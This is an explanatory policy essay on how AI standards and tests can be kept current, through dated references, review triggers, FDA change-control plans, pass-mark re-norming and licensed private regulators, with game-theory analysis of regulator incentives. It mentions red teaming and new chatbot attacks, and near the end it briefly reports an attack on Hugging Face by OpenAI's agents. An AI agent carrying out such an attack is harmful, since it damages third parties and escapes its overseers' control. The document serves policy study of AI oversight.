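Moving the tests to an annex achieves little by itself, because a normative annex is part of the standard and ISO/IEC rules require an amendment, with its own ballots, to change it. Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose a repository outside the standard, which the European standards bodies would maintain. It would link each risk to suitable tests and benchmarks and explain their limitations. Providers could propose new methods and report what they have learned, which would show the standards bodies where an official update is needed.

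When a repository of tests fails, it is typically because nobody maintains it. Tamponi and colleagues suggest the OECD's catalogue of tools as a reference but say it is not up to date. Companies might also fill a repository with tests that their own products pass. Under the proposal, providers' contributions would be only informative, so companies would gain no legal protection by using a newly proposed test. A standard could solve both problems by requiring a test from an approved list and naming a small independent group to add and remove tests using published criteria for validity.

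### Dated and undated references

Standards often refer to other documents for definitions or test methods. Under the ISO/IEC drafting rules, a reference that includes a year means only that edition, while a reference without a year means the latest edition, including any amendments. A reference to a particular clause or table must include the year, because the numbering may change.

Suppose a health standard uses another committee's document to score chatbots' replies. The document's 2027 edition does not count "see a doctor right away" as an emergency referral, but its 2029 edition does. If the standard cites the document without a date, the newest edition applies, so a chatbot that failed under the old edition could pass once the new one is published, even though the health committee never discussed the change. If the standard cites the 2027 edition, it keeps those scoring rules until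 somebody amends it, even if the new rules are better. A sensible compromise is to cite a dated edition and require the health committee to decide, within six months of each new edition, whether to adopt it.

The EU handles harmonised standards in much this way. The Commission cites a particular edition in the Official Journal, so a revised EN 18286 would not give companies a presumption of conformity until the Commission cited the revision too.

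### Duties that follow the state of the art

A law can also require companies to keep up with current expert knowledge without naming any document. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Constitutional Court distinguished three levels of this duty. A farm owner who lived within a mile of a planned nuclear reactor had sued to have its licence revoked. The law allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology", and a lower court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria.

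The table applies the three levels to a laboratory choosing a robustness test for an X-ray tool.

| Level | Which test would satisfy it? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised technical rules | One that most practitioners accept | It lags behind new technology |
| State of the art | An advanced one that has worked in practice, even if most laboratories do not use it yet | Courts and agencies find it harder to establish the facts |
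| State of science and technology | One that reflects the latest scientific findings | Regulators have to follow research closely |

KAN's *Standardization and the state of the art*, an article from the German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, describes the highest level as what is currently technically feasible. The full German judgment is stricter, because it bars the authority from granting the licence if a scientifically necessary precaution is not yet technically possible.

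The court upheld the nuclear law. It reasoned that fixing safety in rigid rules would be "regression at the expense of safety", and that people have to tolerate some legal uncertainty when the alternative is impractical rules or no rules.

The AI Act uses the phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art", which the European Commission's *Article 8* lists alongside a system's intended purpose. The phrase combines general recognition, from the lowest level in German law, with "state of the art", from the middle level. The Commission's definition seems closer to the lowest level because it requires acceptance in the field. An EU court would interpret the phrase independently of German law.

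Drafters who use such a clause need to choose a level, state the date on which a product has to meet it, and say how much cost matters. KAN cites an official guide to the EU's Machinery Directive that addresses some of these points. Under the guide, a maker has to use the most effective technical means generally available on the market, at a cost that is reasonable given the price of such machines and the seriousness of the harm. The maker does not have to use solutions still in development.

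These clauses often leave companies unsure whether following a published standard is enough. German courts have held that a standard may reflect accepted good practice or lag behind it, so a company that follows an old one can still be at fault. The varied wording adds to the confusion, as DVGW, the German gas and water association, reports that legal writers have counted about forty different such clauses in German law.

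### Review dates and expiry dates

A review date obliges somebody to re-examine a standard, but the old text normally stays in force if they do nothing. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for US programmes that commit in advance to re-examining a rule and also gather new evidence for the review. They found that only five of 32 reported initiatives did both. The highway safety agency, for example, had published studies of how well its rules worked, but agency staff interviewed for the paper knew of no rule that had been adjusted as a result.

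The most developed of the five programmes sets limits for air pollution. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review each limit every five years. Scientists at the agency first summarise the health evidence, and outside specialists check the summary. Policy officials then consider whether to recommend a new limit to the head of the agency. This separates the people who assess the evidence from those who decide how to respond.

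Congress also paid for more research on airborne particles, timed for the coming reviews. Studies showed that small particles were the most strongly associated with illness, so the EPA switched from measuring all suspended particles to measuring those under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5. An AI standards committee could use a similar arrangement to replace a poor metric as well as adjust a pass mark.

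But the EPA repeatedly missed the five-year deadline, and several reviews began only after lawsuits and court orders. Elsewhere, McCray and colleagues found six policies that promised reviews every two, three or five years, but could not confirm that any agency had carried out the reviews. A scheduled review needs a budget and someone outside the committee who can enforce the date.

An expiry clause puts more pressure on the committee, because the text lapses unless somebody renews it. But if the committee is late, the public could lose its protection. Drafters can reduce this risk by letting only the legal benefit of passing the test expire. For example, after 1 January 2030 a pass under the 2027 edition might no longer support a presumption of conformity, while providers would still have to run the test and publish the results. Companies would then have a reason to help the committee finish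 on time.

### Revision after a defined event

Some problems cannot wait for the next review. McCray and colleagues count US aviation safety as planned adaptation because the National Transportation Safety Board has teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident. The board recommends changes, but other bodies decide whether to make them. Congress made the board independent of the transport department in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10s failed in flight and critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice. By 2010 the board had issued well over 10,000 recommendations, and the responsible authorities had implemented more than 80% of them.

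A standard for the health chatbot could define what event triggers a review, who decides whether it has happened, and how soon the committee must respond. The event might be three confirmed cases in one year in which a certified chatbot failed to refer someone having a stroke. An independent medical panel would confirm the cases, and the committee would then have 90 days to change the test or publish its reasons for keeping it. Other signs that a standard is out of date, such as scores clustered near the maximum, could trigger a review in the same way.

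A committee with too many sensitive triggers will waste time on false alarms. Suppose it watches ten kinds of failure and reviews the test whenever any kind occurs three times in a year. If each kind normally occurs once a year on average, independently of the others, each has an 8% chance of reaching three in a given year. The committee would then hold at least one unnecessary review in about 57% of years. Raising the trigger to five occurrences would cut this to about 4% of years, but the committee would react more slowly to a real problem. It could keep the trigger at three for the most serious failures.

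### Powers to change a number

When a law contains a number, the legislature can let a regulator change it. The AI Act, for example, allows the Commission to amend the threshold of 10²⁵ operations for systemic risk through a "delegated act". The Commission consults experts and adopts the change, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. Under California's SB 53, a state department recommends updates to the law's definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them.

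Powers to revise a computation threshold are useful because the level of ability that a fixed threshold corresponds to can change. If the computation needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train could be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁴, far below a threshold of 10²⁵.

A regulator may never use its power to change the number, or may use it to please the companies it regulates. The law should therefore state the number's purpose, require the regulator to explain its decision publicly at fixed intervals even if the number stays the same, and limit how far the regulator can change it without a vote.

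### Faster drafting

After someone decides that a standard needs replacing, the new text still has to be written and approved. In its "Zero Drafts" pilot, which began in March 2025, NIST is trying to shorten this work by giving standards bodies a thorough draft at the start. NIST first asks the public which topics to choose and publishes a short paper or outline on each. It then writes a draft, revises it after further comments and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. NIST also wants to involve people who seldom join committees, and accepts comments by email and at meetings that other organisations host.

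NIST chose two of the four topics it had offered. The drafts on documentation and testing were at different stages in the summer of 2026.

NIST's outline *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (September 2025) narrowed the documentation topic to datasets and models, leaving out whole AI systems. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the Center, a US advocacy group, wanted clearer advice on systems too. The omission matters because the same model can behave differently in two products with different instructions and safety filters.

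The first full draft, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, appeared in July. It contains templates for writing comparable descriptions of datasets and models. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), these could help organisations without the resources to write their own. Comments closed on 16 September, and NIST said the next version might be the last before submission.

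NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), which was still an outline at the end of July, puts definitions and a general framework in the main text and summarises current methods in an appendix. This is a form of layering, but such a standard may last partly because it requires so little. The TEVV-Athlon framework described earlier is a separate NIST document.

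NIST plans to send the testing draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the ISO/IEC subcommittee SC 42. If SC 42 takes up the proposal, NIST will have no more influence over the text than an ordinary contributor.

The pilot can save only drafting time. Even if SC 42 accepted a zero draft, the votes, comment periods and publication would take about 44 weeks if every formal stage were needed, plus the time to deal with comments. The documentation draft took 16 months from the start of the pilot. In his slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, who leads the group responsible, treats it as an open question whether the process can speed up standards development.

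A committee can also choose a type of document with fewer stages, such as the ISO/IEC technical specifications and publicly available specifications described earlier. CEN also offers technical specifications, along with "workshop agreements", which the participants in an open workshop approve without a vote by national bodies. A workshop agreement lasts three years and CEN can renew it once. None of these documents can be a harmonised standard, so a company that follows one gains no presumption of conformity. They are a good way to try out a test before making it part of the law.

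### Living guidelines

Medical organisations have developed living guidelines, which *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Automation Into Living Guideline Development* defines as guidelines whose developers can update individual recommendations as soon as relevant evidence appears, or shortly afterwards. A team searches for new studies at set intervals, adds them to the existing evidence, and asks an expert panel to reconsider a recommendation when the evidence meets a criterion agreed in advance. At the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, some teams searched every day, while the team for Australia's stroke guidelines searches every three months, according to *What could health technology assessment learn from living clinical practice guidelines?*.

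Living guidelines suit questions that are important, uncertain and likely to attract new research. *Is it possible to make 'living' guidelines?*, an evaluation of the Australian stroke guidelines, found that developers and users considered the approach feasible, and that it increased trust in the guidelines. The evaluation did not show that the approach improved patients' recovery. The main weakness is the labour needed to keep the guidelines current. *Closing the Guideline Gap*, on heart disease, argues that software could search the literature and prepare summaries, while people still decide what to recommend.

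In 2023 Claudi Bockting and colleagues proposed living guidelines for generative AI, together with an independent scientific body to test systems. *Generative artificial intelligence (GAI) usage guidelines for scholarly publishing* reports calls to revise such guidelines every month or every three to six months.

In practice, updates have been slower. The European Commission launched living guidelines on generative AI in research in 2024 and published a second version in April 2025. The next update came on 8 May 2026, and ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines* (2026) describes it as limited and technical. Updating about once a year may be enough for advice on research integrity, but not for a list of attacks that a chatbot has to withstand.

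A standards committee could adopt the method for its tests by paying a small team to search for new attacks every three months and run them on a few certified systems. If an attack worked on, say, a third of the systems, the committee would vote on adding it to the tests, without needing to reopen the rest of the standard.

### Approving a product's changes in advance

Products change too, and a new assessment after every update can keep improvements from users. Since 2022 US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve planned changes to a medical device in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a webinar on its guidance for AI devices, describes the three parts of a plan:

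- a description of each change the maker intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing the changes, including the performance they have to reach
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, separately and together

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. For each later update, the maker checks whether the plan lists the change, whether it has followed the protocol, and whether the new version has reached the required performance. If so, the maker records its analysis and can release the update without another submission. Otherwise, the maker has to work out whether the ordinary rules require a new submission, which they usually will.

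The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, used such a plan to update their model. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the new version had to meet the original's sensitivity and specificity targets. The makers could not test it on any patient whose data they had used for training, and it had to do no worse than the old version in patient subgroups.

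The FDA also guards against gradual drift. Many devices gain clearance by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the new one must be compared with the version the FDA authorised, not with a version the maker has since modified.

Few companies have used these plans so far. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. The median review that year took 162 days, so a company that produced a new version every four months, and needed a review each time, would finish each version before the FDA had cleared the previous one. A later study, described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, found that most makers still didn't use the plans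 between 2023 and 2025. Companies may find it hard to predict their changes in enough detail, and a plan doesn't help with changes it leaves out.

The AI Act has a similar provision. A substantial modification to a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it during the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. A harmonised standard could settle this by adopting the FDA's three parts.

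### Replacing questions without moving the bar

A laboratory that replaces leaked or outdated questions has to make sure that the pass mark still represents the same level of performance. It can do this with a panel of reference models, which are fixed versions of existing systems. The laboratory runs them on the old and new questions with the same prompts and grading, and adjusts the mark by the difference:

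new mark = old mark − (panel's average on old questions − panel's average on new questions).

If a panel of models averages 92% on the old test set and 86% on the new one, the new set is 6 points harder for these models. A pass mark of 90% on the old set then becomes 90 − (92 − 86) = 84% on the new one. Without this adjustment, a chatbot that would have passed on the old set could fail because it was tested a month later, on the harder set.

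The calculation assumes that the new questions are 6 points harder for every system near the pass mark, not just for the panel on average. That is reasonable only if the old and new questions measure the same ability and the panel resembles the systems under test. Suppose the panel has ten models and their drops in score have a standard deviation of 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average drop then runs from about 4 to 8 points, so the right mark could be from 82% to 86%. Adding models to the panel would narrow this range.

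The panel's scores should also be close to the pass mark. If the panel's score falls from 92% to 86%, a pass mark of 90% would become about 83% under the simple model of ability and difficulty used earlier, which is close to the 84% above. But a pass mark of 75% would become about 62% under that model, compared with 69% if the laboratory subtracted 6 points.

Leaked questions can make the adjustment too large. If the panel models had memorised some of the old answers, their 92% on those questions is too high. Suppose they would have scored 88% without the leak. Then the new questions are only 2 points harder and the pass mark should be 88%, so a mark of 84% would let weaker chatbots pass. The laboratory can avoid this by choosing panel models whose training ended before anyone wrote the old questions. It also needs copies of the models that it can keep running after the developers withdraw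 them.

Small errors accumulate over many replacements. If each adjustment has an independent margin of error of 2 points, the total margin after ten replacements is about 6 points. A laboratory that replaced its questions every month, as China's standard suggests, would reach that point in ten months. It should therefore keep the original questions secret and compare each new set directly with them, or regularly ask doctors to check that a chatbot at the pass mark is still good enough. If the committee wants a stricter test, it should raise the pass mark openly rather than hide the change in harder questions.

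### What revision costs, and who may decide

Every change imposes work on companies that had already complied. If 200 chatbots have certificates and a new test costs €40,000 each, a revision costs their providers €8 million, and annual revisions would cost €40 million over five years. The committee can avoid most of that cost by deciding in advance which changes require a new test. New questions of equal difficulty need to apply only to new products and scheduled retests, but a newly discovered danger may justify retesting every product.

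Transition periods give companies and laboratories time to adapt. After ISO and IEC revised their information security management standard, ISO/IEC 27001, in October 2022, certified organisations had three years to switch to the new version. That would be far too long to keep using a test that misses a serious fault in chatbots.

The order of testing can matter as much as the deadline. Suppose laboratories can retest 20 of the 200 chatbots a month, and the fault initially causes one serious injury a month across all users but is removed from each chatbot when it is retested. If the laboratories work in random order, about five people will be injured before they finish. If ten chatbots serve 80% of users and the laboratories test those first, the expected number falls to about one.

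Frequent revision also makes the law less predictable. McCray and colleagues ask whether it is fair to make someone comply with a rule that the authorities may soon soften or remove. They suspect that many companies would prefer a poor rule to a changing one that upsets their plans, and that public-interest groups fear being outspent each time a rule is reopened. But a planned review can lead to better evidence, because researchers and their funders have little reason to study a rule that everyone regards as permanent. To protect companies from sudden changes, a law can hold each product to the edition of the standard in force when it went on sale, with an exception for serious dangers.

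A harder question is whether a law may bind people to a text that others can later change. If a statute requires companies to follow "the latest edition" of a private standard, a committee can in effect change the law without any public body agreeing. US federal regulations avoid this because agencies incorporate only a particular edition of a document. The German Constitutional Court's Kalkar judgment gives limited support to more flexible laws. The court held that parliament must make the essential decisions itself, but that the executive is better equipped to keep adjusting safety measures. The support is limited because the court was discussing public authorities and courts, not private committees whose members may sell the products.

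The objection is weaker where the standard is voluntary, as it is under a presumption of conformity, and where the change does not affect how much a company has to achieve. A sensible law would therefore require more public control over some changes than others. The table shows a possible arrangement for the health chatbot.

| Part | Who can change it | Safeguard | Notice to certified providers |
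|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to refer urgent cases | Legislature | Ordinary legislative process | Set in the new law |
| Values of *X* and *Y* | Medical regulator | Public consultation, and limits set by law | 12 months, or less if people are in danger |
| Definition of a referral and scoring rules | Standards committee | Regulator approves each edition | 6 months |
| Test cases | Testing laboratory | Comparison with reference models, which an outside statistician checks | None, because the level of performance stays the same |

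## Licensing private bodies to write and update the tests

Committees and testing laboratories lose little when they revise a standard late. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes giving the work to private regulators that compete for customers. A government would decide what AI systems must achieve, license several of these regulators to write and update the detailed rules, and require each developer to buy oversight from one of them. Clark works at Anthropic, a developer that such a system would regulate.

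Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI and keep them current. Standards bodies have more of that skill, but nobody elected them to decide, for example, how much bias a hiring tool may show. The proposal addresses both problems by having governments make those choices and private regulators work out the methods.

### Who decides, who pays and how a regulator loses its licence

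The government sets an outcome, which can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. For the health chatbot, the outcome might be that no more than ten people a year per million users are seriously harmed because it missed an emergency. One private regulator might test chatbots with secret cases, and another might use software to monitor real conversations. Either could change its method without waiting for national bodies to vote.

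Developers pay the private regulator's fees and can switch to a competitor. The regulator can demand access to data, impose requirements and, if the government authorises it, collect fines. Hadfield and Clark expect regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because each has to achieve the outcomes the government sets to get a licence and keep it. The government would audit the results. In banking, it could check a random sample of transactions from each regulator's clients for money laundering. If a regulator did not achieve the outcomes, the government could suspend its licence, attach conditions or revoke it.

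The most detailed example concerns AI models that might help someone make a biological weapon. Licensed companies would attack the models to find weaknesses (red teaming). A government-appointed expert group would license a company if its work "warrants high confidence" that a model would not give such help. The group would start without a pass mark, but it would reassess the companies fairly often and could add precise measures later.

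A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries. Suppose one regulator of face recognition runs statistical tests and another asks a panel of citizens to judge whether the system treats people fairly. A country that distrusts panels could refuse to license the second. A company that wanted to sell there would choose the first. Countries would not have to agree on a common standard.

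### California's voluntary version

Fathom, a US non-profit, has promoted a voluntary version in which "independent verification organisations" assess AI systems, and it sponsored California's SB 813. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the bill's March 2025 text, under which the state's attorney general would have designated private certifiers. Anyone sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified product would have had a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

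The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software, uses it anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held the company or the developer liable. The analysis also warns that certifiers competing for business would be tempted to lower their standards. Trial lawyers argued that courts can already consider whether a company followed good standards. Supporters, including a group of academics, replied that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies and that independent experts could set strong standards while remaining accountable to government.

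Fathom had a stake in the outcome because it hoped to become a certifier. It says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers.

Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported in October that the bill had stalled and that Fathom planned to change the legal protection. The versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators later removed the presumption.

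As amended by June 2026, the bill would have created a seven-member state commission to write safety standards and review them at least once a year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise for every industry. Legislators dropped the commission too. The governor signed the final version on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January.

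| | Hadfield and Clark's proposal | SB 813 in March 2025 | SB 813 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government sets | Outcomes | A general condition of "acceptable mitigation of risk" | Criteria for choosing verifiers |
| Who devises the tests | Private regulators | Private certifiers | Private verifiers |
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | No |
| How a private body loses its status | It fails to achieve the outcomes | Grounds include obsolete methods and significant harm from a certified product | Grounds include conflicts of interest and failure to follow appropriate standards |
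| What a developer gains | Compliance with the law | A defence against most injury claims | An audit that a court can take into account |

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria. Verifiers may charge the developers they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must review its criteria regularly. It could still treat obsolete methods as a reason to remove a verifier, but the law no longer requires it to. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

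In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This changes little, because courts could already consider such evidence, and it gives developers less reason to volunteer for verification. Suppose verification costs $500,000 a year and a developer expects to pay $5 million a year in injury claims. Complete immunity would save it $5 million, and a presumption that defeated a fifth of the claims would save $1 million. An audit report that defeated one claim in 50 would save only $100,000. The stronger protections would attract more developers, but injured people would have to absorb more of their own losses.

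Other legislatures have chosen different versions:

- Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot with up to five verifiers. Fathom says that verified companies will gain "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits.
- Virginia ordered a study in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026). The law, *CHAPTER 426*, tells the state's technology commission to consider, among other things, measurable metrics for levels of risk.
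- In Congress, a draft released in June 2026 would require large frontier developers to retain a federally licensed verifier twice a year. The same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, which Fathom describes as building a competitive market of verifiers.

The June draft is closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal than SB 813 is, because developers would have to take part.

### Would competition keep the tests current?

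Hadfield and Clark expect a market to attract investors and engineers to AI testing. Staff who understand the newest systems could leave AI companies and found private regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws heavily on their proposal, adds that competing organisations would try different ways of governing. Competition would probably make tests cheaper, since a regulator that automated a two-week test could charge less.

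Licensing private regulators is less likely to make the tests stricter. Suppose a regulator discovers a new attack on chatbots and adds it to its tests, and each client has to spend €1 million on a fix. Clients could avoid the expense by switching to another regulator that still used the old test. To prevent this, the government would have to penalise the second regulator for missing the attack, so it would need to know about the attack too.

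Credit-rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. An earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), describes how US financial regulators came to rely on the ratings of a few approved private agencies. In the 1970s these agencies switched from charging investors to charging the organisations whose bonds they rated. The government protected them from liability, and a 2006 law barred the financial regulator from controlling their methods. In the 2008 financial crisis, whole classes of securities fell from the top rating to junk almost overnight.

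Competition did not correct the problem. The paper cites evidence that Standard & Poor's, after errors had damaged its reputation, recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. Regulators could also hardly threaten to remove an agency's approval, because so many financial rules relied on the ratings. Hadfield and Clark would avoid this by limiting market shares and making it easy to switch. They can also fairly say that the government never held the agencies to an outcome, as their proposal centrally requires.

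Aircraft certification shows what can happen when the government neglects its duty to check private safety work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own staff do much of its safety work. Under an older system, manufacturers paid these engineers, who reported directly to the FAA. Manufacturers later began managing them too. In 2014, one inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing the FAA's work and reviewed the work of nine. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after Boeing introduced poorly documented flight software. We can learn little about competition from this case, because Boeing was in effect checking itself. An independent regulator would remove that conflict, but it would still depend on Boeing's fees.

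Evaluators can find it hard to stay independent of AI companies even when those companies don't pay them fees. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

If a government assigned private regulators to clients at random and paid them centrally, as in the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors, the regulators would be more independent but would no longer compete for clients. The government could keep some competition by assigning more clients to the regulators that performed best.

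### A model of vigilant and lax regulators

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory to study how a government should reward private regulators. In its model, two AI companies race for a prize. With the values used for the main results, each company can expect about 50 units if both are careful. A careless company works 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Against a careful rival, it can expect 1.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 60 units, so a company is tempted to take the risk. If both are careless, each can expect only 30.

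Each regulator first chooses whether to be diligent or lax, and the companies see its choice. A diligent regulator catches a careless company 60% of the time and slows it to half the speed of a careful one, which is enough to make carelessness unprofitable. A lax regulator catches nobody. Diligence costs the regulator 1 unit, and the government offers to pay 1.2 units per company.

Bova and colleagues compared two ways of making that payment. A "bounty" goes only to regulators that catch a careless company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from any that let a careless company through. The table gives the regulator's resulting profit or loss.

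| How companies behave | Bounty: diligent | Bounty: lax | Vigilant payment: diligent | Vigilant payment: lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always careless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Careful only under a diligent regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

A regulator earns more by being diligent than by being lax only under the vigilant payment, and only if companies adjust to the regulator. A larger bounty of, say, 2 units would make it profitable to catch companies that are always careless. But companies that adjust would become careful, so a diligent regulator would have no bounties to collect.

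The researchers then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that mostly copied their more successful peers and occasionally tried something else. Nearly all the regulators became lax and the companies careless with bounties, whereas with vigilant payments regulators were often diligent and companies took fewer risks. Some regulators still lapsed, because a lax regulator earns more than a diligent one once all its companies are reliably careful.

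The model does not test whether competition keeps standards current. In the model, companies cannot choose a lenient regulator, and tests never become outdated because a diligent regulator's detection rate stays at 60%. The model also assumes that there is no bribery or collusion and that the government always discovers which careless companies a regulator missed.

Bova and colleagues also compared the market with direct government regulation that had the same detection rate. Government regulation deterred all harmful carelessness, but it also slowed companies whose risks were worth taking under the model's assumptions, so the market did better overall. But the basic model includes only the damage a disaster does to the company itself, so a company that works four times as fast with a 50% chance of disaster counts as a benefit to society. When the researchers added large harms to other people,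 excessive regulation mattered much less, which suggests that direct regulation would compare better with the market.

### Judging the private regulators

The proposal works only if the government can measure outcomes well enough to tell good regulators from bad ones. It can do this where harm is common. Suppose two private regulators each oversee cars that drive 100 million miles a year. If one regulator's cars have 100 crashes with injuries and the other's have 150, the difference is too large to plausibly be chance, though the government would still have to check that the cars drove on similar roads.

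Comparing regulators by their records is much harder for rare disasters. Suppose models under one regulator would contribute to a biological attack once in 100 years on average, and models under another once in 20 years. After five years, there is about a 74% chance that neither regulator's record includes an attack. The government would have to examine the regulators' tests instead. To rely on those tests, it would need evidence that they measure what they are supposed to, which many AI safety tests lack.

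One partial solution is for the government to give each regulator models with planted weaknesses. With 50 weaknesses, about 98% of the time a regulator that finds 80% on average would score higher than one that finds 60%. However, the government can plant only weaknesses it already knows about, so it could not tell whether a regulator would notice a new kind.

Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would need its own experts and a reliable budget, but they argue that all regulation depends on the government's ability and willingness to oversee it, and that their system makes oversight easier. Officials might have to judge five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. They could compare data from several regulators, and each would have a reason to expose competitors that cheated. Developers' fees would cover part of the cost.

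This is a good reply for products such as self-driving cars, which have many accidents to count and enough companies to support several regulators. It is weaker for the most advanced AI models, because the most serious harms are too rare to count and, as Hadfield and Clark themselves say, two or three developers would be too few to sustain a competitive market. For those models, a government could still license outside testers, but it would do better to choose and pay them itself than to let developers choose their own.
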